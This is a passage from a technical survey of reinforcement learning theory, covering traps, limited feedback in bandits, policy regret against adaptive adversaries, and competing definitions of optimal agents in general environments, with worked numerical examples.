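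Ryabko asked what follows if some learner is optimal in every environment in a class. In this example no learner, Bayesian or otherwise, reaches the best average in both environments, so the example does not give a negative answer to his question.

An agent can also fall into a trap over several steps. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* describes an opponent in repeated Matching Pennies, where both sides choose heads or tails each round, and the player wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. Suppose the opponent has a secret string of ten choices and tosses a fair coin for the first ten rounds. If the player's first ten choices match the string, the opponent plays tails from then on, and the player can win every later round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps tossing the coin, and the player's average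 payoff tends to 0 whatever it does.

The coin tosses carry no information about the string. Since there are 1,024 possible strings, every player has at least one opponent against whom its chance of success is at most 1/1,024. A Bayesian predictor with 1,024 equally likely candidates has an extra loss of at most 10 bits in total, but a player with the same uncertainty loses almost everything it could have won against that opponent.

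Ryabko and Hutter attribute the difficulty of active learning in countable classes to traps, and much of the theory assumes there are none. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) lists the usual ways of doing this. One can, for instance, reset the agent periodically or require that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only by how well it does from where it is now. An agent in "hell" then counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

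Plaut and colleagues allow traps but give the agent a mentor, who shows on request what they would do in the current situation. The agent can also apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones. Under standard further assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor tends to 0, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The mentor lets the agent learn where an untried action leads, which it cannot safely find out for itself.

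### Evidence about one action at a time

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, even where no mistake is permanent. The simplest case is the bandit, a gambling machine with several levers, each of which pays with its own fixed probability. Ryabko notes that the bandit has no traps, and describes it as a set of sequences, only one of which the learner observes at each step.

Suppose the agent knows that the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.5. The left lever pays 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.3, and the agent gives the two equal weight. The left lever's expected payoff is then 0.55, so an agent that maximises its next reward tries it first. If the true probability is 0.8, the lever still fails to pay on this first try with probability 0.2. After such a failure, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on 0.8 from 0.5 to about 0.22, and the left lever's expected payoff falls to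 about 0.41.

The agent switches to the right lever, whose results give it no information about the left one, so the weight stays at 0.22 and the agent never goes back. Because of one unlucky pull, it loses 0.3 per cycle forever. If the agent could see what both levers would have paid, later results would outweigh the unlucky one. Ten more results from the left lever, eight of them payouts, would raise the weight to 0.98.

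This agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that maximised its expected reward over a longer period would also account for the value of information, so it would try the left lever more times. But according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, even Bayes-optimal agents do not explore general classes of environments completely.

A simple remedy for bandits is to pull a random lever at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and otherwise pull the one with the best record. The expected number of random pulls in the first million steps is only about 14, so they barely reduce the average reward per step. But their number grows without limit, so the agent eventually learns each lever's expected reward. The same method is dangerous in environments with traps, because if a fatal action is always available, the agent will eventually take it with probability 1.

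Limited feedback also slows learning. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of many possible actions is correct. With 1,000 actions, each failure rules out only one candidate, so for any order of trials there is an environment in which the agent fails 999 times before it succeeds. By contrast, a predictor choosing among 1,000 equally weighted binary sequences makes at most nine mistakes if it always predicts the symbol with more weight, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The 999 failures do not affect the agent's long-run average, but they rule out the kind of finite-time bound that holds for prediction.

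### Data that depend on the learner

An agent's actions can make its data non-stationary even when the rule behind the environment stays fixed. Suppose two levers pay with fixed probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and an agent pulls the better one first. If the first pull pays, the agent keeps that lever forever, and if not, it switches to the other one forever. The probability of a reward is 0.8 in the first cycle and $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.74$ in every later one. The long-run frequency of rewards is 0.8 with probability 0.8, and 0.5 with probability 0.2. The reward sequence is not stationary, and the result of the first pull affects the probability of every later reward.

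The agent's choices also bias simple statistics. Suppose an agent pulls the better lever, which pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and pulls it a second time only if the first pull paid. Its average payoff is 0 with probability 0.2, 1/2 with probability 0.16 and 1 with probability 0.64. The expected average is 0.72, below the true 0.8, because the agent stops after a first failure and so never averages it with a second pull.

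A method designed for stationary data may therefore fail on an agent's records. Bayesian updating works better because the policy's factors cancel out of Bayes' rule. The components don't have to be stationary or predict what the agent will do.

### What Bayesian updating still guarantees

Fixing a policy $\pi$ turns the true environment $\mu$ into an ordinary process $\mu^\pi$, and the mixture environment $\xi$ into an ordinary mixture $\xi^\pi$ of such processes. If the prior gives $\mu$ a positive weight $w(\mu)$, then for every history

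$$\xi^{\pi}(h_n)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu^{\pi}(h_n).$$

This is the inequality behind the passive results, so by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem the mixture's forecasts converge to the true ones in total variation, with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this argument. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by considering an outside observer who knows the policy and only watches. The observer faces a passive prediction problem and has the same posterior weights as the agent.

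An agent with a fixed policy can still learn, because a learning algorithm is itself a policy. The result covers even the Bayes-optimal policy, which can be computed from the mixture before the first cycle.

Accurate forecasts lead to accurate estimates of reward. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_t)$ be the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$. To keep the sum finite, the theory weights the rewards by a discount, a list of positive weights with a finite total, and divides by the total weight still to come. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. Two models then differ in value by at most their total variation distance, which yields on-policy value convergence:

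$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0\qquad\text{with }\mu^\pi\text{-probability }1.$$

In the long run, the agent correctly estimates how much reward its own policy will bring.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to learners whose forecasts converge only for the next few cycles, provided that a fixed number of cycles always carries nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With weights of $0.99^t$, the next 459 cycles always carry 99 per cent of it, but with weights of $1/t^2$, the number needed grows as about $99t$, so forecasts for any fixed number of cycles may not be enough. If the forecasts are accurate only on average over time, the estimated values are also accurate on average, under the same condition on the discount.

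### Why nothing follows about other actions

The unlucky agent with the two levers satisfies this guarantee. It pulls the right lever forever and gets the 0.5 per pull that it expects. But it believes the left lever would yield 0.41 on average, when the true average is 0.8. No future observation will correct this belief, because the two environments in its mixture differ only in the left lever. Both assign the same probability to every result the agent now sees, so their weights don't change. The agent in "hell" also predicts its rewards perfectly.

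*Exploration Potential* states that on-policy convergence does not imply that the agent's model of the environment approaches the truth, and that the agent may never learn the value of the optimal policy. If the agent underestimates the value of a better policy, it has no reason to follow that policy and so may never discover the error.

One can also see this in the mathematics. Let $v$ be the total variation distance between the forecasts of $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ after history $h$. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ next and then sees result $e$ is $\pi(a\mid h)\,\xi(e\mid ha)$ under the mixture and $\pi(a\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid ha)$ in truth. These differ by at most $v$, so

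$$\bigl|\xi(e\mid ha)-\mu(e\mid ha)\bigr|\ \le\ \frac{v}{\pi(a\mid h)}.$$

If the agent takes the action with probability 0.01 and $v$ has fallen to 0.0001, its forecast for that action is off by at most 0.01. If the probability is 0, there is no bound. An agent that keeps trying every action with at least some fixed positive probability therefore learns the immediate consequences of each one.

It may still take an extremely long time to learn what a *sequence* of unusual actions leads to. If each action has probability 0.01, a particular sequence of ten has probability $10^{-20}$, and $v$ must fall well below that before the bound guarantees anything about what follows the sequence. This doesn't matter for a bandit, whose payoffs depend only on the current action, but in a general environment a reward may depend on such a sequence.

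### Comparison with experts

Regret compares a learner with the best expert on the same data. In a reactive environment, the agent would have seen different data if it had followed that expert.

De Farias and Megiddo use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to show what goes wrong. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

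An agent that always defects earns $5+99=104$ in 100 rounds. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and against those same moves constant cooperation would have earned only 3. The agent's regret against both constant strategies is therefore 0. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300.

De Farias and Megiddo propose an algorithm that gives the opponent time to react to each expert. In phase $i$, it picks a random expert with probability $1/i$ and otherwise one with the best average reward so far. It follows an expert for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, and so on. An expert's average includes only the rewards the algorithm earned while following that expert. With the payoffs above, the outcome depends on the length of a phase. The table assumes that the agent defected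 just before a phase of cooperation and cooperated just before a phase of defection.

| Rounds in the phase | Average reward from cooperating | Average reward from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.04 |

Against any opponent, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as the best that any expert achieved while the algorithm was following it. De Farias and Megiddo need a further condition to show that it also matches the average the best expert would have achieved alone. They call an opponent flexible if an expert's expected average reward over the next $s$ rounds approaches the same limit after every history, with an error of at most $c/s^{\tau}$ for some constants $c$ and $\tau>0.25$. Tit-for-Tat is flexible towards both constant strategies because it remembers only one round. The opponent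 with the secret string is not flexible, because the limit depends on the first ten rounds.

In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo later dropped the reward an expert would earn "if followed exclusively" as a general standard, because no algorithm can always learn it. They replaced it with the highest long-run average reward that the expert can secure after every possible history. In the two-environment trap, this value is 0 for every expert, because after some histories the reward is 0 forever, so the guarantee holds only trivially.

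### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made the criticism of regret precise. In round $t$, the player takes an action $a_t$ and suffers a loss $\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on all its actions so far. Standard regret against a constant action $y$ is

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\;-\;\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},y).$$

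The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the player plays $y$ while the adversary reacts to the actions the player really took. An algorithm can even achieve low regret by provoking the adversary into making every action equally bad, because the comparison action $y$ then does just as badly. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), standard regret has no natural interpretation once the adversary adapts.

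Policy regret replaces the second term with the loss the player would have suffered by playing $y$ from the start:

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\;-\;\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

The two definitions agree if losses depend only on the current action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, with regret measured in rewards, the standard regret is 0 and the policy regret is 196.

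Arora and colleagues proved that for every player there is an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory against which policy regret relative to the best constant action grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Take an action $y$ that the player chooses first with probability $p>0$. The adversary sets the loss to 0 in round 1. In every later round, it sets the loss to 1 if the player's first action was $y$ and to 0 otherwise, regardless of the current action. The player's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, while always playing any other action has a loss of 0. With two actions, the adversary can choose $y$ so that $p\ge1/2$, which makes the policy regret over 1,000 rounds at least 499.5. Standard regret is 0 because all actions available in a given round have the same loss.

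This adversary is the two-environment trap in another form. It needs no cunning, only a permanent memory of one action. The impossibility result therefore does not apply when memory is limited, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. Arora and colleagues then convert any algorithm with low standard regret against adaptive adversaries into one with low policy regret, by repeating each chosen action for a batch of $\tau>m$ rounds and reporting only the average loss to the original algorithm. Earlier actions can affect only the first $m$ rounds of each batch. If the original algorithm's regret after $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the new one's policy regret is at most

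$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

With $R(J)=\sqrt J$, $m=1$, a million rounds and batches of 100, this comes to 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. Longer batches reduce the harm from the adversary's memory but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. Arora and colleagues observe that limited memory plays much the same role here as recovery from mistakes does in Ryabko and Hutter's work.

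### Exploration as a separate problem

A mixture's log-loss guarantee still holds in a reactive environment, but only for the history the agent produced. The theory of prediction does not cover how to choose which history to produce. In his 2020 book, Ryabko suggests breaking learning problems into building blocks and solving these separately. He conjectures that there may be three: prediction, exploration and hypothesis testing (deciding from data whether a given hypothesis is true). Other problems, including reinforcement learning, might then reduce to these.

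Ryabko offers this only as a conjecture "on a very high level", without proving it or precisely defining such a reduction. The bandit example supports separating exploration from prediction, since the agent correctly forecasts the results of the lever it pulls but still chooses the wrong lever. On this view, a countable prior could supply good forecasts while a separate rule decided what to try. A Bayes-optimal agent has no separate rule, because its prior and discount together determine how much it explores. Its prior must therefore both give good forecasts and lead to enough exploration, and Ryabko's theorems show only that a countable prior can give good forecasts.

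## What "optimal in every environment" can mean

Ryabko's prediction theorems compare a predictor's probabilities with the true ones. Researchers have not agreed on a standard of comparison for agents, whose mistakes can change what they are still able to achieve. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the main difficulty as finding a notion of optimality that is "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable". *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of agents for general environments, still listed this as an open problem.

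The following example distinguishes the main proposals. An agent stands on a ledge beside an open door and receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle it stays there. In one environment, the pit, going through the door brings a reward of 0 in that cycle and every later one. In another, the garden, going through before cycle 10 has the same result, but going through at cycle 10 or later brings a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one. The agent cannot tell from the ledge which environment it is in. It stays for nine cycles and goes through the door at cycle 10. The environment is the pit, so the agent earns 4.5 in total.

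### Long-run average reward

Ryabko and Hutter give all rewards equal weight. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, they define the lower and upper limiting averages

$$\underline V(\nu,\pi)=\liminf_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m r_t,\qquad \overline V(\nu,\pi)=\limsup_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m r_t .$$

If the upper and lower averages equal the same constant with probability 1, that constant is the policy's limiting average $V(\nu,\pi)$. The benchmark $V^*_\nu$ is a policy's limiting average that no other policy's upper average exceeds, and the definition covers only environments that have such a policy. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if $V(\nu,\pi)=V^*_\nu$ for every $\nu$ in the class.

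In the pit, $V^*_\nu$ is 0.5, because an agent can stay on the ledge forever. The agent that leaves at step 10 has an average reward of $4.5/m$ after $m$ steps, which tends to 0, so it fails. An agent that earned nothing for a million steps and then 0.5 at every step would pass, because a fixed loss divided by $m$ tends to 0. An agent can therefore lose any fixed amount of reward and still meet this criterion, as long as it doesn't permanently lose the opportunity to earn the optimal average.

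Ryabko and Hutter also define a weaker property, upper self-optimizing, which requires only that the agent's upper average match the best possible upper average. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and an agent alternates between them in blocks, with the $n$th block $n$ times as long as everything before it. Its average is at least $n/(n+1)$ after a good block and at most $1/(n+1)$ after a bad one. Its upper average is 1, so the agent is upper self-optimizing, even though its average keeps returning to nearly 0.

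For environments with traps, they lower the benchmark to the limiting average that an agent can still attain after every finite history, much as de Farias and Megiddo do for experts. In the pit this value is 0, so every policy reaches it.

### One policy for each horizon

An older version uses expected reward over a fixed lifespan. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, allows a different policy $\pi_m$ for each number of cycles $m$. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu,m}$ be the expected sum of the first $m$ rewards, and $V^{*}_{\nu,m}$ the largest such sum that any policy attains. He calls the sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ self-optimizing if, for every $\nu$ in the class,

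$$\frac1m\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu,m}-V^{\pi_m}_{\nu,m}\bigr)\to 0 .$$

This can differ sharply from what a single policy achieves. Consider an environment in which the agent either saves or collects. It receives a reward of 0 while saving. Once it has saved for $k$ cycles and starts to collect, it receives 1 per cycle for $k$ cycles and 0 from then on. With a lifespan of 1,000 cycles, the best plan is to save for 500 and collect for 500, for an average of 0.5, and the same even split works for every lifespan. But a single policy that runs forever either never collects or receives only a finite total reward, so its limiting average is 0.

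Hutter calls the dependence on $m$ the unattractive side of his result, since the result does not describe one agent that improves over time. Moving the horizon along with the agent does not solve this. He warns that planning up to step $k^2$ at step $k$ can produce very poor policies. In the saving environment, for example, such an agent never collects once it has begun to save, because its plan always leaves enough time to make further saving worthwhile.

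The agent that leaves the ledge at step 10 also fails this version if it does so for every lifespan. However, a sequence of policies passes if $\pi_m$ goes through the door in cycle $m$, the last in its lifespan. The policy then loses at most $0.5/m$ per cycle, and anything that happens afterwards does not count under the criterion.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

Discounted value needs no fixed lifespan. If $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight of step $t$ and $\Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\cdots$ is the weight still to come, the value of a policy is

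$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{t-1})=\frac1{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf E^{\pi}_{\nu}\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{t-1}\Bigr],$$

and $V^*_\nu(h_{t-1})$ is the highest value of any policy after that history. Without the division by $\Gamma_t$, every policy's value would shrink to 0 over time.

How far ahead such an agent looks depends on how fast the weights fall. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the effective horizon as the number of cycles that carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

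$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing beyond this horizon can change the value by more than $\varepsilon$.

Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. The ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is then $\gamma^k$, which does not depend on $t$, so the horizon is the same at all times. For the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, each term equals $1/t-1/(t+1)$, so the sum telescopes to $\Gamma_t=1/t$. The ratio is $t/(t+k)$, and the horizon is $t(1/\varepsilon-1)$, rounded up. At time $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on the next $t$ steps, a stretch about as long as the agent's past. The weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ lie in between, with a horizon that grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt t$.

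| Weights | Cycles that carry half the remaining weight at step 10 | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99^t$ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 5 | about 44 | about 1,387 |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

How much value an agent loses by taking a detour depends on its horizon. With weights $0.99^t$, ten cycles with a reward of 0 instead of 1 lower the agent's value by about 0.096 at any step. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the same detour lowers it by $10/(t+10)$, which is 0.5 at step 10 and 0.00001 at step 1,000,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defend growing horizons by noting that people generally become less short-sighted as they get older.

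### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter compare the agent's value with the best value available from the same history. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$ and produces the history $h$, the gap is $V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first $n$ steps does.

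*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a third version, asymptotic optimality in mean, in which the expected gap tends to 0. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to requiring that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two versions, neither of which implies the other.

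For example, take the two levers that always pay 1 and 0, with geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gap is at least 0.1 before each bad pull, so it does not tend to 0 in mean. But each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps, and bad pulls become rarer, with only ten in the first 1,000 steps. The average gap therefore tends to 0, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

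A second agent divides time into phases, with phase $n$ running from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$. It pulls the bad lever throughout phase $n$ with probability $1/n$, independently of the other phases, so its expected gap tends to 0. But the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent has infinitely many bad phases. At the end of each bad phase, that phase makes up about half of all the steps so far, so the average gap does not tend to 0.

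For the agent in the pit, again with $\gamma=0.9$, the gap at step 1 is $0.5\times0.9^9$, or about 0.19. It grows to 0.5 at step 10, just before the agent goes through the door. After that, the best attainable reward and the agent's own reward are both 0, so the gap stays at 0. The agent therefore meets all three versions, even though it can never earn reward again. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable for learners in environments where some mistakes can't be undone.

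If the class contains both the pit and the garden, asymptotic optimality doesn't only excuse the mistake of going through the door in the pit, it even requires it. In the garden, an agent that stays on the ledge forever has a gap of 0.5 at every step from step 10 on, so an asymptotically optimal agent must leave with probability 1. The ledge looks the same in the pit, so the agent must leave with probability 1 there too. Leike and colleagues recommend taking the criterion "with a grain of salt" because it requires an agent to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure.

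No policy is self-optimizing for this pair, because getting the best average means staying in one environment but leaving in the other. But leaving at step 10 is strongly asymptotically optimal for the pair. So the same class can meet Ryabko's condition, that some learner is optimal in every environment of the class, under one criterion and fail it under another.

The two criteria disagree because they use different benchmarks. The benchmark is 0.5 if one compares from the start and 0 if one compares from inside the pit. Discounting does not cause the disagreement. According to Ryabko and Hutter, limiting average reward and the limit of discounted future reward coincide under quite general conditions, and in the pit both are 0.

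In his discounted setting, Hutter uses a stricter form of "self-optimizing". As Lattimore and Hutter describe it, the gap must tend to 0 along every infinite history, including those the policy would never produce. No policy can meet this requirement in both the pit and the garden, because along the history in which the agent stays on the ledge forever, the gaps in the two environments add up to 0.5 from step 10 on, so they cannot both tend to 0.

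### Strong, weak and the length of exploration

An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal must eventually stop exploring in long stretches. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong criterion for all deterministic computable environments, if the discount is computable. In one environment, the first lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the second gives 0. Pulling the second lever throughout a stretch that carries a quarter of the remaining discount weight would put the agent at least 1/8 below the best value, so it must stop doing this after some step $T$. A second environment is identical until the agent pulls the second lever throughout such a stretch after step $T$, and from then on that lever gives 1. The agent never does this, so it gets at most 0.5, while the best value is at least 0.75. In 2016 Leike and colleagues left open whether a policy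 that randomises could do better.

The weak criterion permits infinitely many exploratory stretches, provided they take up a vanishing share of the time. With geometric discounting, stretches that grow as slowly as $\log t$ eventually exceed any fixed horizon, and Lattimore and Hutter used such stretches to build a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the stretches must grow in proportion to $t$. Suppose the second lever now pays 0.25. If the agent pulls it from step $t$ to step $2t$ for infinitely many $t$, the average gap cannot vanish. If it does so only finitely often, there can be another environment where reaching a reward takes one more such stretch, which the agent never makes. So for these weights no policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class.

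### Regret against the best policy

The policy regret of Arora and colleagues compares an agent with constant actions. Leike and colleagues compare it with every policy:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbf E^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Bigr]-\mathbf E^{\pi}_{\mu}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Bigr].$$

The rewards are undiscounted, and both sums begin at step 1. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$ tends to 0. In the pit, the agent's regret after $m\ge 10$ steps is $0.5m-4.5$, or 495.5 after 1,000 steps. The agent fails this criterion because $R_m/m$ tends to 0.5.

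The best competing policy may change with $m$, as in Hutter's version with fixed lifespans. Every policy therefore has linear regret in the saving environment, even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. The best total for $m$ cycles is about $m/2$, and an agent that collects after saving for $k$ cycles never earns more than $k$.

Leike and colleagues proved that asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret under two further conditions. One concerns the environment. Suppose one agent follows any policy, however bad, for $t-1$ steps and then switches to the optimal policy, while another follows the optimal policy throughout. The difference between their expected values from step $t$ on must tend to 0 as $t$ grows. The pit violates this condition because the values of the ledge and the pit always differ by 0.5.

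The other condition is that the discount's weights must be positive and never increase, and its horizon must grow more slowly than $t$. An agent whose horizon grows in proportion to $t$ might repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of that horizon, losing reward comparable to everything it has earned so far.

Geometric discounting satisfies the condition on the discount but makes the condition on the environment very hard to meet. If recovering from a mistake always takes ten cycles without reward, the agent loses a fixed share of the value each time, so the difference never tends to 0. With weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the share lost in those ten cycles tends to 0, and the horizon still grows slowly enough to satisfy the condition on the discount.

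The converse of the theorem is false. The agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 10 after 1,000 steps, but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class if no other policy has at least the same value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one, with values measured from the start. Hutter regarded this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, and in a small class the condition can rule policies out. If the class consists of the pit and the garden, a policy that goes through the door at step 5 is not Pareto optimal, because staying on the ledge is better in both. Leaving at step 10 is Pareto optimal, since it is the best possible policy in the garden.

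Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy $\pi$ and any rival supposed to beat it, they construct a "buddy environment" that rewards $\pi$ and punishes the rival.

Since the rival does better than $\pi$ in some environment, there is a history that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions and future rewards still carry weight. The buddy environment first reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. If the agent then takes the action $\pi$ would take, every later reward is 1, and otherwise every later reward is 0. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least as good in every environment.

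When the policy of leaving at step 5 is compared with staying, its buddy environment gives a reward of 0.5 in each of the first four cycles. After that, the reward is 1 forever if the agent goes through the door at step 5 and 0 forever if it does not. Once the class includes this environment, staying no longer beats leaving at step 5.

The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs only one finite history and one action. It also needs only finite memory, so the result holds for smaller classes too, as Leike and Hutter note. An agent that repeats the same action forever is Pareto optimal in all these classes. Proving that a Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal in such a class therefore gives no reason to prefer it to another agent, and an answer to Ryabko's question needs a criterion that some policies fail.

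### Bayes-optimality

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the value under the mixture, which at the start equals the weighted average $\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^\pi_\nu$. Hutter also expresses this as "balanced Pareto optimality", which means that if another policy does better in some environments, its prior-weighted gains there cannot exceed its prior-weighted losses elsewhere. For example, a policy that loses 0.1 in an environment of weight 0.1, and does no worse in any other, can gain at most 0.5 in an environment of weight 0.02.

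Whether the agent in the pit is Bayes-optimal depends on its prior, not on where it ended up. With weight 0.6 on the garden and 0.4 on the pit, it expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle from going through the door at step 10 and 0.5 from staying. Going through earlier would bring nothing in either environment, so going through at step 10 is the best policy under this prior. With the weights swapped, the best policy is to stay forever.

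Under the usual assumptions of the general theory, every prior has a Bayes-optimal policy if the discount has a finite sum, but which policies are Bayes-optimal depends on the prior. The other criteria in the table are defined without a prior, so one can ask whether a Bayesian learner meets them.

| Criterion | What one compares | From which history | Are early mistakes forgiven? |
|---|---|---|---|
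| Self-optimizing | Limiting average reward with the best attainable in that environment | The start | Lost reward yes, lasting damage no |
| One policy for each horizon | Expected average over $m$ cycles with the best for that $m$ | The start | Lost reward yes, lasting damage no |
| Self-optimizing, discounted | Future value with the best still attainable | Every possible history | Yes, but the policy must do well after any mistakes |
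| Strong asymptotic optimality | Future value with the best still attainable, with a gap that tends to 0 with probability 1 | The agent's own | Yes, including traps |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The same gap, averaged over time | The agent's own | Yes, including traps |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The same gap, in expectation | The agent's own | Yes, including traps |
| Sublinear regret | Expected total reward with the best policy for each $m$ | The start | Lost reward yes, lasting damage no |
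| Pareto optimality | Values in all environments with those of each rival | The start | No, but an advantage in another environment can make up for them |
| Bayes-optimality | Prior-weighted value with that of every policy | The start | No, but only their expected cost under the prior counts |

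## Which classes of environments allow an optimal learner

Ryabko's question is about classes for which some learner is optimal in every environment. Hutter's theorem on Bayes-optimal policies also assumes that a self-optimizing policy exists. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for classes that have such a policy, using long-run average reward as the criterion. Their 2008 paper adds results for environments where recovery is slow or impossible.

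### Recoverable and value-stable environments

An agent that doesn't know its environment will make mistakes, so Ryabko and Hutter require environments in which it can recover from them. An environment is recoverable if, after every history that can occur in it, some policy reaches the best upper limiting average with probability 1. The pit is not recoverable, because an agent inside it can never average 0.5 again. An environment where one early mistake leads to a million steps without reward can still be recoverable.

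Value-stability adds to recoverability a limit on how long recovery takes, which may otherwise grow with the number of mistakes. Ryabko and Hutter explain it by comparing two people. Person A takes $k$ steps, possibly all bad, then learns what the environment is and acts optimally from then on. Person B has acted optimally from the start. In a value-stable environment, A's later rewards fall short of B's by a total that grows more slowly than $k$, apart from random fluctuations.

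Formally, a value-stable environment $\nu$ has a best limiting average $V^*_\nu$ and a list of benchmark rewards $r^\nu_1,r^\nu_2,\ldots$ whose running average tends to $V^*_\nu$. One can think of these as B's expected rewards. After every history $h_{k-1}$ there must be a policy for A whose rewards $r_i$ satisfy

$$\mathbf P\Bigl(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^\nu_i-\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r_i\;>\;d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\;\Big|\;h_{k-1}\Bigr)\le\varphi_\nu(n,\varepsilon).$$

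The difference between the two sums is the amount by which A falls behind B from step $k$ to step $k+n$. The term $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)$ allows for losses while recovering from the first $k$ steps, and $d_\nu(k,\varepsilon)/k$ must tend to 0. The term $n\varepsilon$ allows for random fluctuations, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. With $d_\nu=\sqrt k$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that has acted badly for 10,000 steps may lose up to 100 while recovering, plus 0.01 for each later step.

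The function $\varphi_\nu$ bounds the probability that A exceeds this allowance. Its sum over all $n$ must be finite, so with probability 1, A exceeds the allowance for only finitely many $n$. The bound must also be the same for every history, so a bad history cannot delay the point at which A's average becomes reliable.

### An optimal policy for every countable class

Ryabko and Hutter proved that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. Their proof constructs the policy from a list of the environments, and the construction is easiest to follow when they are all deterministic, because a single wrong prediction then rules out an environment.

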